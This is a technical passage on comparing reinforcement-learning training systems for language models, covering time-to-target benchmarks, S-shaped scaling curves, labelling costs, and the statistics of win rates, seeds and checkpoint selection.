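Dividing reward by GPU-hours is an unreliable way to compare runs, because adding a constant to every reward score can change which run has the higher ratio. Suppose one run ends with a mean proxy reward of 1.7 after 24 GPU-hours, and another ends with 1.0 after 16. The ratios are 0.071 per GPU-hour for the first run and 0.063 for the second. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the reward model's predictions about which response is preferred, but the ratios become 0.28 and 0.38, so the second run now has the higher one.

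Measuring reward as the gain since the start of training sets a common zero point, but the size of a point can still differ between reward models. An overconfident reward model might score two answers 2 points apart when a 1-point gap would match people's preferences. Some developers also rescale the scores before training.

Even a ratio based on win rates is unfair to longer runs. Most runs improve fastest at the beginning, so the ratio favors stopping almost immediately. If the company's assistant reaches a 62% win rate after 24 GPU-hours, it has gained 12 points over an even split, or 0.5 points per GPU-hour. If training had stopped after 6 GPU-hours with a 56% win rate, the gain would have been 1 point per GPU-hour.

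### Time to a fixed target

The established way to measure time to target is *MLPerf Training*, a set of benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons. Each benchmark specifies a dataset and a quality target, such as 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet images, and measures how long a model takes to reach that target. In the "closed" division, everyone must train the same model, so nobody can get a faster time by choosing one that is easier to train.

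Training times vary by chance, so submitters repeat each benchmark a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. The averages still vary by roughly 5% for most benchmarks. To guard against lucky runs, the rules also adjust a run's time to the expected number of passes through the data if it needs fewer than the reference version does with the same settings. A run that took 90 minutes for 9 passes, when 10 were expected, would count as about 100 minutes.

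A quality target is especially useful when a shortcut makes each step faster but less effective. In the June 2026 round, v6.0, submitters used several methods of calculating with 4-bit numbers. MLCommons (2026) points out that the accuracy threshold shows how much these choices affect performance. A method that halves the time per step but needs three times as many steps would take 1.5 times as long to reach the target.

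Training time alone doesn't show how much hardware a submitter used. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* that it trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times the hardware made training only 2.7 times as fast, so total GPU time rose from 189 to 276 hours. A developer paying by the GPU-hour would choose the slower run, though one in a hurry might accept the extra GPU time.

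All of these examples come from pretraining or supervised learning. MLPerf once had a reinforcement learning benchmark, Mini Go, in which a network learned to play Go until it won half its games against a fixed earlier checkpoint. Mini Go last appeared in v2.1, and reinforcement learning was then absent until v6.1, which came out in November 2026. That round added GRPO training of Qwen3.5, an open language model with 397 billion parameters. Google describes this as the first MLPerf benchmark for agentic reinforcement learning, where a model carries out a task over many steps.

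The new benchmark's target is 69% accuracy on coding tasks. Google reached 76.5% in 18.02 minutes on 640 of its own chips. The large overshoot suggests that accuracy passed the target between two checks, which would make the recorded time later than the true crossing. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its newest chips delivered 1.4 times the performance of their predecessors on this benchmark with 64 GPUs, and twice the performance on DeepSeek-V3 pretraining with 1,024 GPUs. Faster chips may help reinforcement learning less than pretraining, but the two comparisons used different models and numbers of GPUs.

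### Why a learned reward makes the target harder to define

A benchmark for training against a reward model would need a way to determine when an assistant has become good enough. It would have no equivalent of the rules that determine the winner in Go or the tests that usually come with coding tasks.

The proxy reward can't serve as the target, because the winner might be whichever system finds the reward model's errors fastest. Human comparisons would be independent of the reward but expensive. A benchmark that required five runs of each system, with 300 comparisons at each of ten checkpoints, would need 15,000 comparisons per submission. At the company's rates, that would take 500 hours of work and cost $7,500. The raters would also have to apply the same standard every year for results from different rounds to be comparable.

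A judge model is cheaper, and one with public weights could stay the same for years, but that would give submitters time to learn which answers it scores highly. The organisers could hold back some prompts and occasionally compare the judge's verdicts with people's, though the null model's high scores show that secret prompts alone are not enough.

Quality can also pass the target and then decline. A policy might reach a 60% win rate at step 500 and fall to 55% by step 700, and a benchmark that stopped at the first crossing would miss the decline. Requiring the policy to stay above 60% for several checks would help and would exclude some crossings due only to lucky prompt sampling. The organisers would also need to limit side effects, because a system could otherwise reach the target sooner by making answers much longer or less factually accurate.

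The benchmark's designers would also have to decide whether everyone must use the same reward model. Requiring a shared one would limit the comparison to training systems. If submitters could use their own, the benchmark would compare whole recipes, and differences in reward variance or accuracy could easily outweigh any difference in software.

### Two systems and two winners

In an invented example, the company tests two training systems on the same eight GPUs, with the same starting assistant, reward model and prompts. System A completes 100 steps an hour and system B completes 160. The company records proxy reward at every step. Every 45 minutes it also measures the win rate against the starting assistant on fresh prompts, using a judge model from another family.

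| Measure | System A | System B | Faster system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per hour | 100 | 160 | B |
| Proxy-reward target | 400 steps, 4 hours | 480 steps, 3 hours | B |
| 60% win rate | 600 steps, 6 hours | 1,080 steps, 6.75 hours | A |

The time to reach a target is the number of steps needed divided by the number of steps per hour. B runs 1.6 times as many steps per hour as A, so it reaches a target first if it needs fewer than 1.6 times as many steps. B reaches the proxy-reward target first because it needs only 1.2 times as many steps, but A reaches a 60% win rate first because B needs 1.8 times as many.

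The arithmetic is the same whatever causes B to learn more slowly. One possible cause is that B makes several updates on each batch, which in Noukhovitch's experiments moved the policy further from its starting point for the same win rate. B takes 12.5% longer to reach the quality the company wants, but the company would conclude that B was a third faster if it measured only the time to reach the proxy-reward target.

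The full curves show that A isn't better at every budget.

| Hours | Win rate with A | Win rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| 4.5 | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| 7.5 | 62.2% | 60.7% |

B is ahead for the first four and a half hours and would reach a 55% target about half an hour before A. A developer could therefore make B look good by choosing a low target or a short budget, while reporting only true numbers. For a fair comparison, the company has to choose a target before seeing the results, and the target has to be close to the quality it plans to release.

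Time to target also needs a target that both systems can reach. If B levelled off at 61%, it would never reach 62%, and the company could only compare quality at a fixed budget. A fixed budget is the natural choice for a developer who has rented eight GPUs for one night.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not a fair substitute for a short run, because many developers lower the learning rate gradually as a run approaches its planned end. A run planned for three hours may therefore beat the three-hour checkpoint of a run planned for eight. To compare systems at three hours, the company should plan both runs to last three hours.

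### Curves that level off at different heights

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such curves, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether they could predict the rest of a run from its early part. The rewards came from maths problems with checkable answers. Quality was the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems, measured every 100 steps with 16 answers to each problem.

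They found that quality followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It rose slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelled off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (R_{\max} - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. The ceiling $R_{\max}$ is the accuracy the curve would approach with unlimited compute, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain. The exponent $s$ controls how steeply accuracy rises. A change in method can therefore make a policy learn faster, by lowering $C_{\text{mid}}$ or raising $s$, without changing $R_{\max}$.

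Suppose two recipes both start at 20% accuracy and have $s = 1$. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60% and takes 2,500 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| 3,500 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 20,000 | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% | 59.0% |

The fast recipe reaches 40% accuracy after 2,000 GPU-hours and the slow one after 2,500. Only the slow recipe reaches 55%, after 17,500 GPU-hours. Anyone who compared them only at 1,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a large run.

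Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, they also separated changes that affect the ceiling from those that mostly affect speed. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the generation and training programs, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The choice of loss function also changed the ceiling considerably. The order of the training problems and the way rewards were normalised mainly affected speed.

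Asynchronous training also affected speed more than the ceiling. PipelineRL levelled off at similar accuracy to a system that generates a large batch and splits it into several updates, but it got there with much less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle. It worked best when the training GPUs could get at most eight steps ahead of the generation GPUs. These results are fairly strong evidence that a well-tuned asynchronous system can be faster without ending up less accurate, at least on maths.

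For the final test, the team combined the best choices into one recipe and trained the same model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half. In a similar test on a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

In their survey of post-training methods, Wang and colleagues report that a larger model matched a smaller one's accuracy with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That figure excludes pretraining, which a developer choosing a model size may also have to pay for. They also note that longer answers and larger batches raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress, so both changes would look like mistakes in a short test.

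The first part of a run is not informative enough to fit the curve, and Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Google's whole MLPerf run used about 192 chip-hours. The models and chips are too different for a direct comparison, but a benchmark that short probably measures early speed rather than the ceiling.

The formula also can't predict a collapse, because it never turns downwards. Khatri and colleagues report that some of the design choices they tested became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes a smaller example, in which a 4-billion-parameter model was trained repeatedly, with rewards from software tests, on 160 tasks that the model could already solve at least some of the time. Two public recipes, adapted to this model and these tasks, each reached about 70% reward. One then collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks,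 and the other fell from 70% to 36% within two updates before it recovered. Both would have passed a time-to-target test with a target of 70% reward.

A learned reward makes the formula harder to apply. In Khatri's experiments, accuracy on fresh problems was both the reward and the measure of quality, and it couldn't exceed 100%. Proxy reward has no such limit, so its curve may not level off. Win rate has a limit, but overoptimization can make it peak and then fall. An S-curve fitted to the rising part would wrongly predict a plateau. A developer using a reward model should report the policy's peak win rate, when it occurred, and how far the win rate had fallen by the end of training.

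Early speed can also be a poor guide to later results with learned rewards. Training with some of Razin's proxies was faster at first than training with the gold reward, but it levelled off sooner. Those runs were far shorter than Khatri's and had no human judges, so they show that the ranking can change, but not how often this happens in large chat runs.

### Labels are a second budget

All of these curves have compute on the horizontal axis, but the company spent far more on labels than on compute. Suppose two methods both reach a 60% win rate. The first uses 6,000 comparisons and 24 GPU-hours, and the second uses 3,000 comparisons and 72 GPU-hours, perhaps because it trains several reward models and averages their scores. At 50 cents a comparison and $3 a GPU-hour, the first costs $3,072 and the second $1,716. The second method uses three times as much GPU time but costs about 44% less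 overall.

Labelling also takes longer than training. At two minutes each, 6,000 comparisons take 200 hours, or a full working week for five people. Doubling the speed of the three-hour training run would bring the release forward by 90 minutes.

The company can measure label efficiency by plotting quality against the number of comparisons. It would fit reward models on, say, 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 comparisons, train a policy with each and measure the win rates. Each set should cover many different prompts, unlike the smallest sets in Aouad's experiments. Each policy also needs its own stopping point, because a policy trained against a weaker reward model is likely to peak sooner. If Aouad's law is roughly right, the curve will be nearly flat by 6,000 comparisons.

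It could also choose more carefully which pairs to label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.045 when the gap is 3, so a label on a close pair gives more than five times as much information as one on an obvious pair.

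Labeling close pairs can still waste money if people have no preference between the answers. An ensemble of reward models can help distinguish these pairs from the ones where a label would be useful. If five reward models all predict that people will split 50/50, another label will probably add little information. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, at least some of them must be wrong, and a label helps to show which. Because similar reward models can share errors, the company should also label some randomly chosen pairs.

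Kim and colleagues found that Llama learned the preferences better from their chosen 5% of the pairs than from the full dataset, which suggests that careful selection might greatly reduce the training data needed. They selected from pairs that already had labels, so they reduced computing but not labelling. However, their criteria, such as a large difference in length, don't depend on which answer people preferred, so a developer could try applying them before paying for labels.

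Five percent of the company's own pairs, or 275, is unlikely to be enough. Kim's team used DPO on a model that had already had preference training, and in Gao's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

### Tuning and failed runs

A system's time to target also depends on how well its developer has tuned it. In its statement for MLPerf v6.0, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) reports that its first run of Llama 3.1 405B, on a single rack of 72 GPUs, took 475 minutes to reach the target. Shortening the warm-up, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate is still rising, cut this to 158 minutes. Reducing the batch size as well cut it to 50 minutes. The hardware was the same, so the ninefold improvement came from settings. These were pretraining runs in the "open" division, which has looser rules, but reinforcement learning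 has the same problem. Snowflake complains that researchers often compare new algorithms with baselines that are not fully tuned.

The simplest remedy is to give both systems the same tuning budget and report the best result each achieves. A developer who already knows one system well has an unfair advantage with it, and should at least mention that experience.

Failed runs belong in the total as well. If each attempt costs $c$ GPU-hours and succeeds with probability $p$, and failures are independent and use the full time, the expected cost of one success is

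$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A system that needs 24 GPU-hours per run and succeeds three times out of four uses an average of 32 GPU-hours per successful run. A faster system that needs 16 GPU-hours per run but fails half the time uses the same amount. Developers can often stop a failing run early, which favours systems whose failures are easy to recognise. Failures are harder to recognise when the reward is learned.

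A developer who copies Khatri's recipe benefits from 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments without having to run them, but may still have to retune the recipe for a reward model, since the original experiments didn't use one.

### A minimal joint report

The company could report on the two systems in one table, alongside the hardware, answer length and stage times that any speed report needs. It should also name the judge and state when it chose the target. In this version, with a few more invented figures, staff have also checked 100 answers from each system's 60% checkpoint for factual errors.

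| What to report | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a 60% win rate | 6 hours | 6.75 hours |
| GPU-hours to a 60% win rate | 48 | 54 |
| Win rate after 3 hours | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| Win rate after 7.5 hours | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Average answer length at 60% | 310 tokens | 420 tokens |
| Answers without factual errors at 60% | 91 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Comparisons used to fit the shared reward model | 5,500 | 5,500 |
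| GPU-hours for the full 7.5-hour run | 60 | 60 |
| GPU-hours for tuning and failed runs | 80 | 160 |
| Total computing cost | $420 | $660 |

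## How large must a difference be to count as a gain?

After 7.5 hours of training, system A's assistant had a win rate of 62.2% and system B's had 60.7%. Both numbers would change if the company repeated the experiment, so the 1.5-point gap could be luck. It is evidence of a gain only if it is clearly larger than the gaps that chance produces between equally good systems.

| Source of chance | What changes in a repeat |
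|---|---|
| Test prompts | The company draws different customer questions |
| Sampled answers | The policy answers the same question differently |
| Judges | Other people judge the pair, or the judge model changes its verdict |
| Policy training | A new random seed changes the order of the prompts and the rollouts the policy learns from |
| Reward-model training | A new seed produces a reward model with different errors |

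Most published intervals cover only the prompts and the sampled answers.

### How precise is one win rate?

For $n$ independent comparisons and a win rate $p$, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give a margin of error of about 3.5 points for results near 50%. The margin shrinks with the square root of $n$, so a one-point margin needs about 9,600 comparisons, which would cost the company $4,800. The company's 62% result, from 300 pairs, has an interval from 56.5% to 67.5%.

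A test needs more data than these margins suggest, because chance can make a real gain look smaller than it is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 51%, the company would need about 19,600 comparisons. With 300, it can reliably detect only gains of at least about 8 points over an even split.

In *OpenRLHF* (2024), a comparison with a learned reward used too few prompts to support the paper's conclusion that PPO outperformed DPO. On 160 prompts, the PPO policy beat the starting model 63.5% of the time and the DPO policy beat it 60.1% of the time, each with a standard error of 3.83 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between these win rates has a standard error of 5.4 points, so equally good policies would often show a gap as large as the one observed.

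With one answer per prompt, the formula already includes the luck of sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two parts. If the policy answers each prompt $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{prompt difficulty}) + \frac{\text{average answer variance}}{K}\right)$$

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make answers less random, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

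Sampling noise can be large on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated public models trained with rule-checked rewards on maths. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On this test, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% over ten evaluations, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points due to sampling alone. Most of the reinforcement learning variants built on that model showed no significant improvement across the six tests, but DeepScaleR clearly improved, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024.

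### Paired and related prompts

Testing two policies on the same prompts narrows the interval for their difference, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Suppose policy A beats the old assistant on 186 of 300 prompts and policy B does so on 171, a difference of 5 points. If the results are treated as separate samples, the margin for that difference is 7.8 points. If the verdicts differ on only 45 prompts, with A ahead on 30 and B on 15, the margin for the paired difference is 4.3 points, which is small enough for the same data to show a difference between the policies.

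Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that two typical models had to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Related prompts widen the interval. If the company's 300 questions came from 60 customers, five from each, and every customer's five comparisons had the same result, the test would contain only 60 independent results and the margin would be 12 points instead of 5.5. Real clusters are less extreme, but Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

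Judgments also cluster by judge. If three people judge 100 pairs each, the 300 judgments reflect only three people's tastes. A judge model's consistent bias doesn't average out, however many pairs it judges.

### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

All the answers in a test come from one trained policy, so a lucky training run raises the whole score. A million prompts would be enough to measure that policy's quality almost exactly, but not to tell whether the same method would produce another policy as good.

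*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a policy three times with a reward for accuracy and measured the "dependence gap", part of a test of faithful reasoning, for each run. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. The variation between runs was also larger than the difference between the two reward objectives in the experiment.

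Wang similarly found that, on one question-answering test, models that differed only in their training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than chance in the choice of questions would explain. A significant result can correctly show that two policies differ even when the same method produced both.

Repeated runs with rule-checked rewards often give similar scores when researchers average several tests. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six maths tests, although their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. For coding, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations between runs of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Scores varied much more in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter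 model. Most standard deviations there were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9.

The amount of noise also depends on the measure. *QLPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a method meant to shorten answers, using three runs of each and rule-checked rewards. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 68.7% with GRPO and 69.0% with the new method, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Average length fell from 9,256 tokens to 6,753, with standard deviations of 1,076 and 830. These runs are good evidence that the new method shortens answers, but they provide no evidence that it improves accuracy.

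If the standard deviation between runs is $s$ and the true gain is $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly

$$16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that means 16 runs each for a 5-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain. The formula is too optimistic when it gives only one or two runs, because the developer also has to estimate $s$.

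Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the margin of error on the difference between them. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new method beat GRPO on maths by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three shared seeds. With only three pairs, the estimate of the spread is poor, so the 95% margin is 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. The margin around the average gain of 2.2 points is still only 0.4 points, compared with about 1.2 if the pairing is ignored. Runs with the same seed can still diverge, so pairing won't always help this much.

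Variation between runs affects fitted curves as well. Khatri and colleagues repeated their recipe three times and found that the estimated performance ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way. They suggest an error margin of 2 points. The 9-point rise they attributed to 32-bit calculations far exceeds that margin.

### Two layers of luck with a learned reward

There is much less evidence from repeated runs for learned rewards. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a summarization project that trained the starting model, reward model and policy of its 1-billion-parameter version with four seeds each. Across its model sizes, some PPO seeds produced overoptimized policies, so the seed can affect whether quality peaks and then falls before a run ends. More often, developers train once. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*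 (2026) compares PPO with supervised fine-tuning in 15 configurations, but it calculates its intervals from the spread of rewards over prompts, not from repeated runs.

Reward models with similar accuracy can favor different answers. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracies on held-out preferences had standard deviations below 1 point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time, and policies became closely tuned to the reward model used to train them.

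Fine-tuning alone also introduces variation. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models trained under identical conditions scored the same answer differently, with a typical standard deviation of about 2 points on a 20-point scale. Some of this variation comes from the models having different zero points. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers varied less, though its average variance on chat prompts was 2.37, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

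Repeating only the policy training therefore underestimates the uncertainty. If a developer fits $R$ reward models, trains $P$ policies with each and tests every policy on its own sample of prompts, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{RP}$$

Suppose the company's standard deviations are 3 points for the reward model, 2 for the policy and 2.8 for a 300-pair test. The average score of four policies has a standard error of 3.5 points if they are all trained with one reward model, and 2.3 points if each is trained with a different one. The second plan costs only $54 more, for three extra reward models at 6 GPU-hours each. Neither standard error includes the variation due to which preference pairs the company happened to collect.

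### Ten equal checkpoints

Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the reported number, as it can with private versions on Chatbot Arena. Imagine ten checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the old assistant, so each has a true win rate of 50%. The company tests each on 300 fresh pairs, which is like tossing a fair coin 300 times for each checkpoint. The standard error is 2.9 points, and a typical set of results, sorted from best to worst, would be:

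54.4%, 52.9%, 51.9%, 51.1%, 50.4%, 49.6%, 48.9%, 48.1%, 47.1%, 45.6%.

If the company reports only the best checkpoint, it claims a gain of 4.4 points. There is also a 22% chance that at least one checkpoint has a 95% interval entirely above 50%. If the company tests the best checkpoint on 300 new pairs, the expected result is 50%. If it used the same prompts for all ten checkpoints, they would share some of their errors and the inflation would be smaller, about 3.1 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

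Trying many settings has the same effect. Suppose the company trains one policy with each of ten equally good settings, and training luck has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measured result will be about 5.4 points above the true average. Retesting that policy on new prompts removes only about 3.6 of those points. The other 1.8 are a real advantage of this policy, but they came from a lucky training run, and another run with the same setting would not be expected to repeat them. Retesting on new prompts is therefore enough to support a claim about one policy, but not a claim about a setting, which requires new training runs.

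Choosing a checkpoint is still worthwhile if the choice and the final test use different data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the Claude Code checkpoints chosen by a proxy score scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than its final checkpoints in all five subjects.

Developers can also choose among metrics. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a policy that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each difference would have to exceed 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96.

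*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how the choice of seed and metric can together affect a comparison. It compares a variant of GRPO with the original on AIME problems, using rule-checked rewards. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct.

| Training seed | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Gain in pass@256 (points) |
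|---|---|---|
| 42, the main experiment | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

Of the three seeds, the main one happened to be the most favourable on both measures. Pass@256 improved in every run, but the gain in pass@1 disappears when averaged across the seeds. Readers can see this difference only because the paper reports all three.

### Uneven tuning and uneven machines

A developer who compares the best of 20 settings of a new method with a single setting of the old one gives the new method 20 chances to get a lucky result. If all the settings are equally good and single results have a standard deviation of 3 points, the new method will appear about 5.6 points better on average. Any real benefit from tuning adds to this bias.

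Tuning also matters at test time. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, so they recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Oat-Zero, a reinforcement learning method, raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 82.9%.

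Hardware can change quality scores too. The same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters in Hochlehnert's tests. In *AgriManager* (2026), a benchmark for crop management, one checkpoint gave different results on 6 of 128 episodes when run on two machines with the same type of GPU but different drivers.

Speed tests need repeated launches too, as Pulipaka's timings showed, because averaging the company's 120 step times from a single launch can't account for variation between launches. Suppose three launches of system A average 86, 90 and 94 seconds a step, and three of system B average 85, 88 and 91. B looks 2 seconds faster, but the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 8 seconds. Alternating the launches of A and B would keep gradual changes in the machine from biasing the comparison.

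### A short protocol

*AgriManager* is a good model for reporting repeated runs. Its main tables cover 30 set-ups with three seeds each and leave out the single runs from an earlier version of the paper. The 90 runs took 1,054 GPU-hours, and the paper says that three seeds show the direction and spread of an effect but are too few for formal significance tests. The company could do the following:

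1. Before training, write down the main measure, the baseline, the number of runs and the smallest gain worth having. Any other measure counts as exploratory.
2. Give the new method and the baseline the same tuning budget.
3. Choose settings and checkpoints with one set of prompts, then use new prompts for the final test.
4. Repeat the whole process with new seeds, including the reward model.
5. Report every run, including those that failed, with the average and the spread.

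A full repeat costs $240, including a new reward model and 300 human comparisons. Suppose four repeats give win rates of 57%, 60%, 61% and 66%. The average is 61%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points. That margin is no smaller than the original one from 300 pairs, but it applies to what the company can expect from its training method, not just to one policy.
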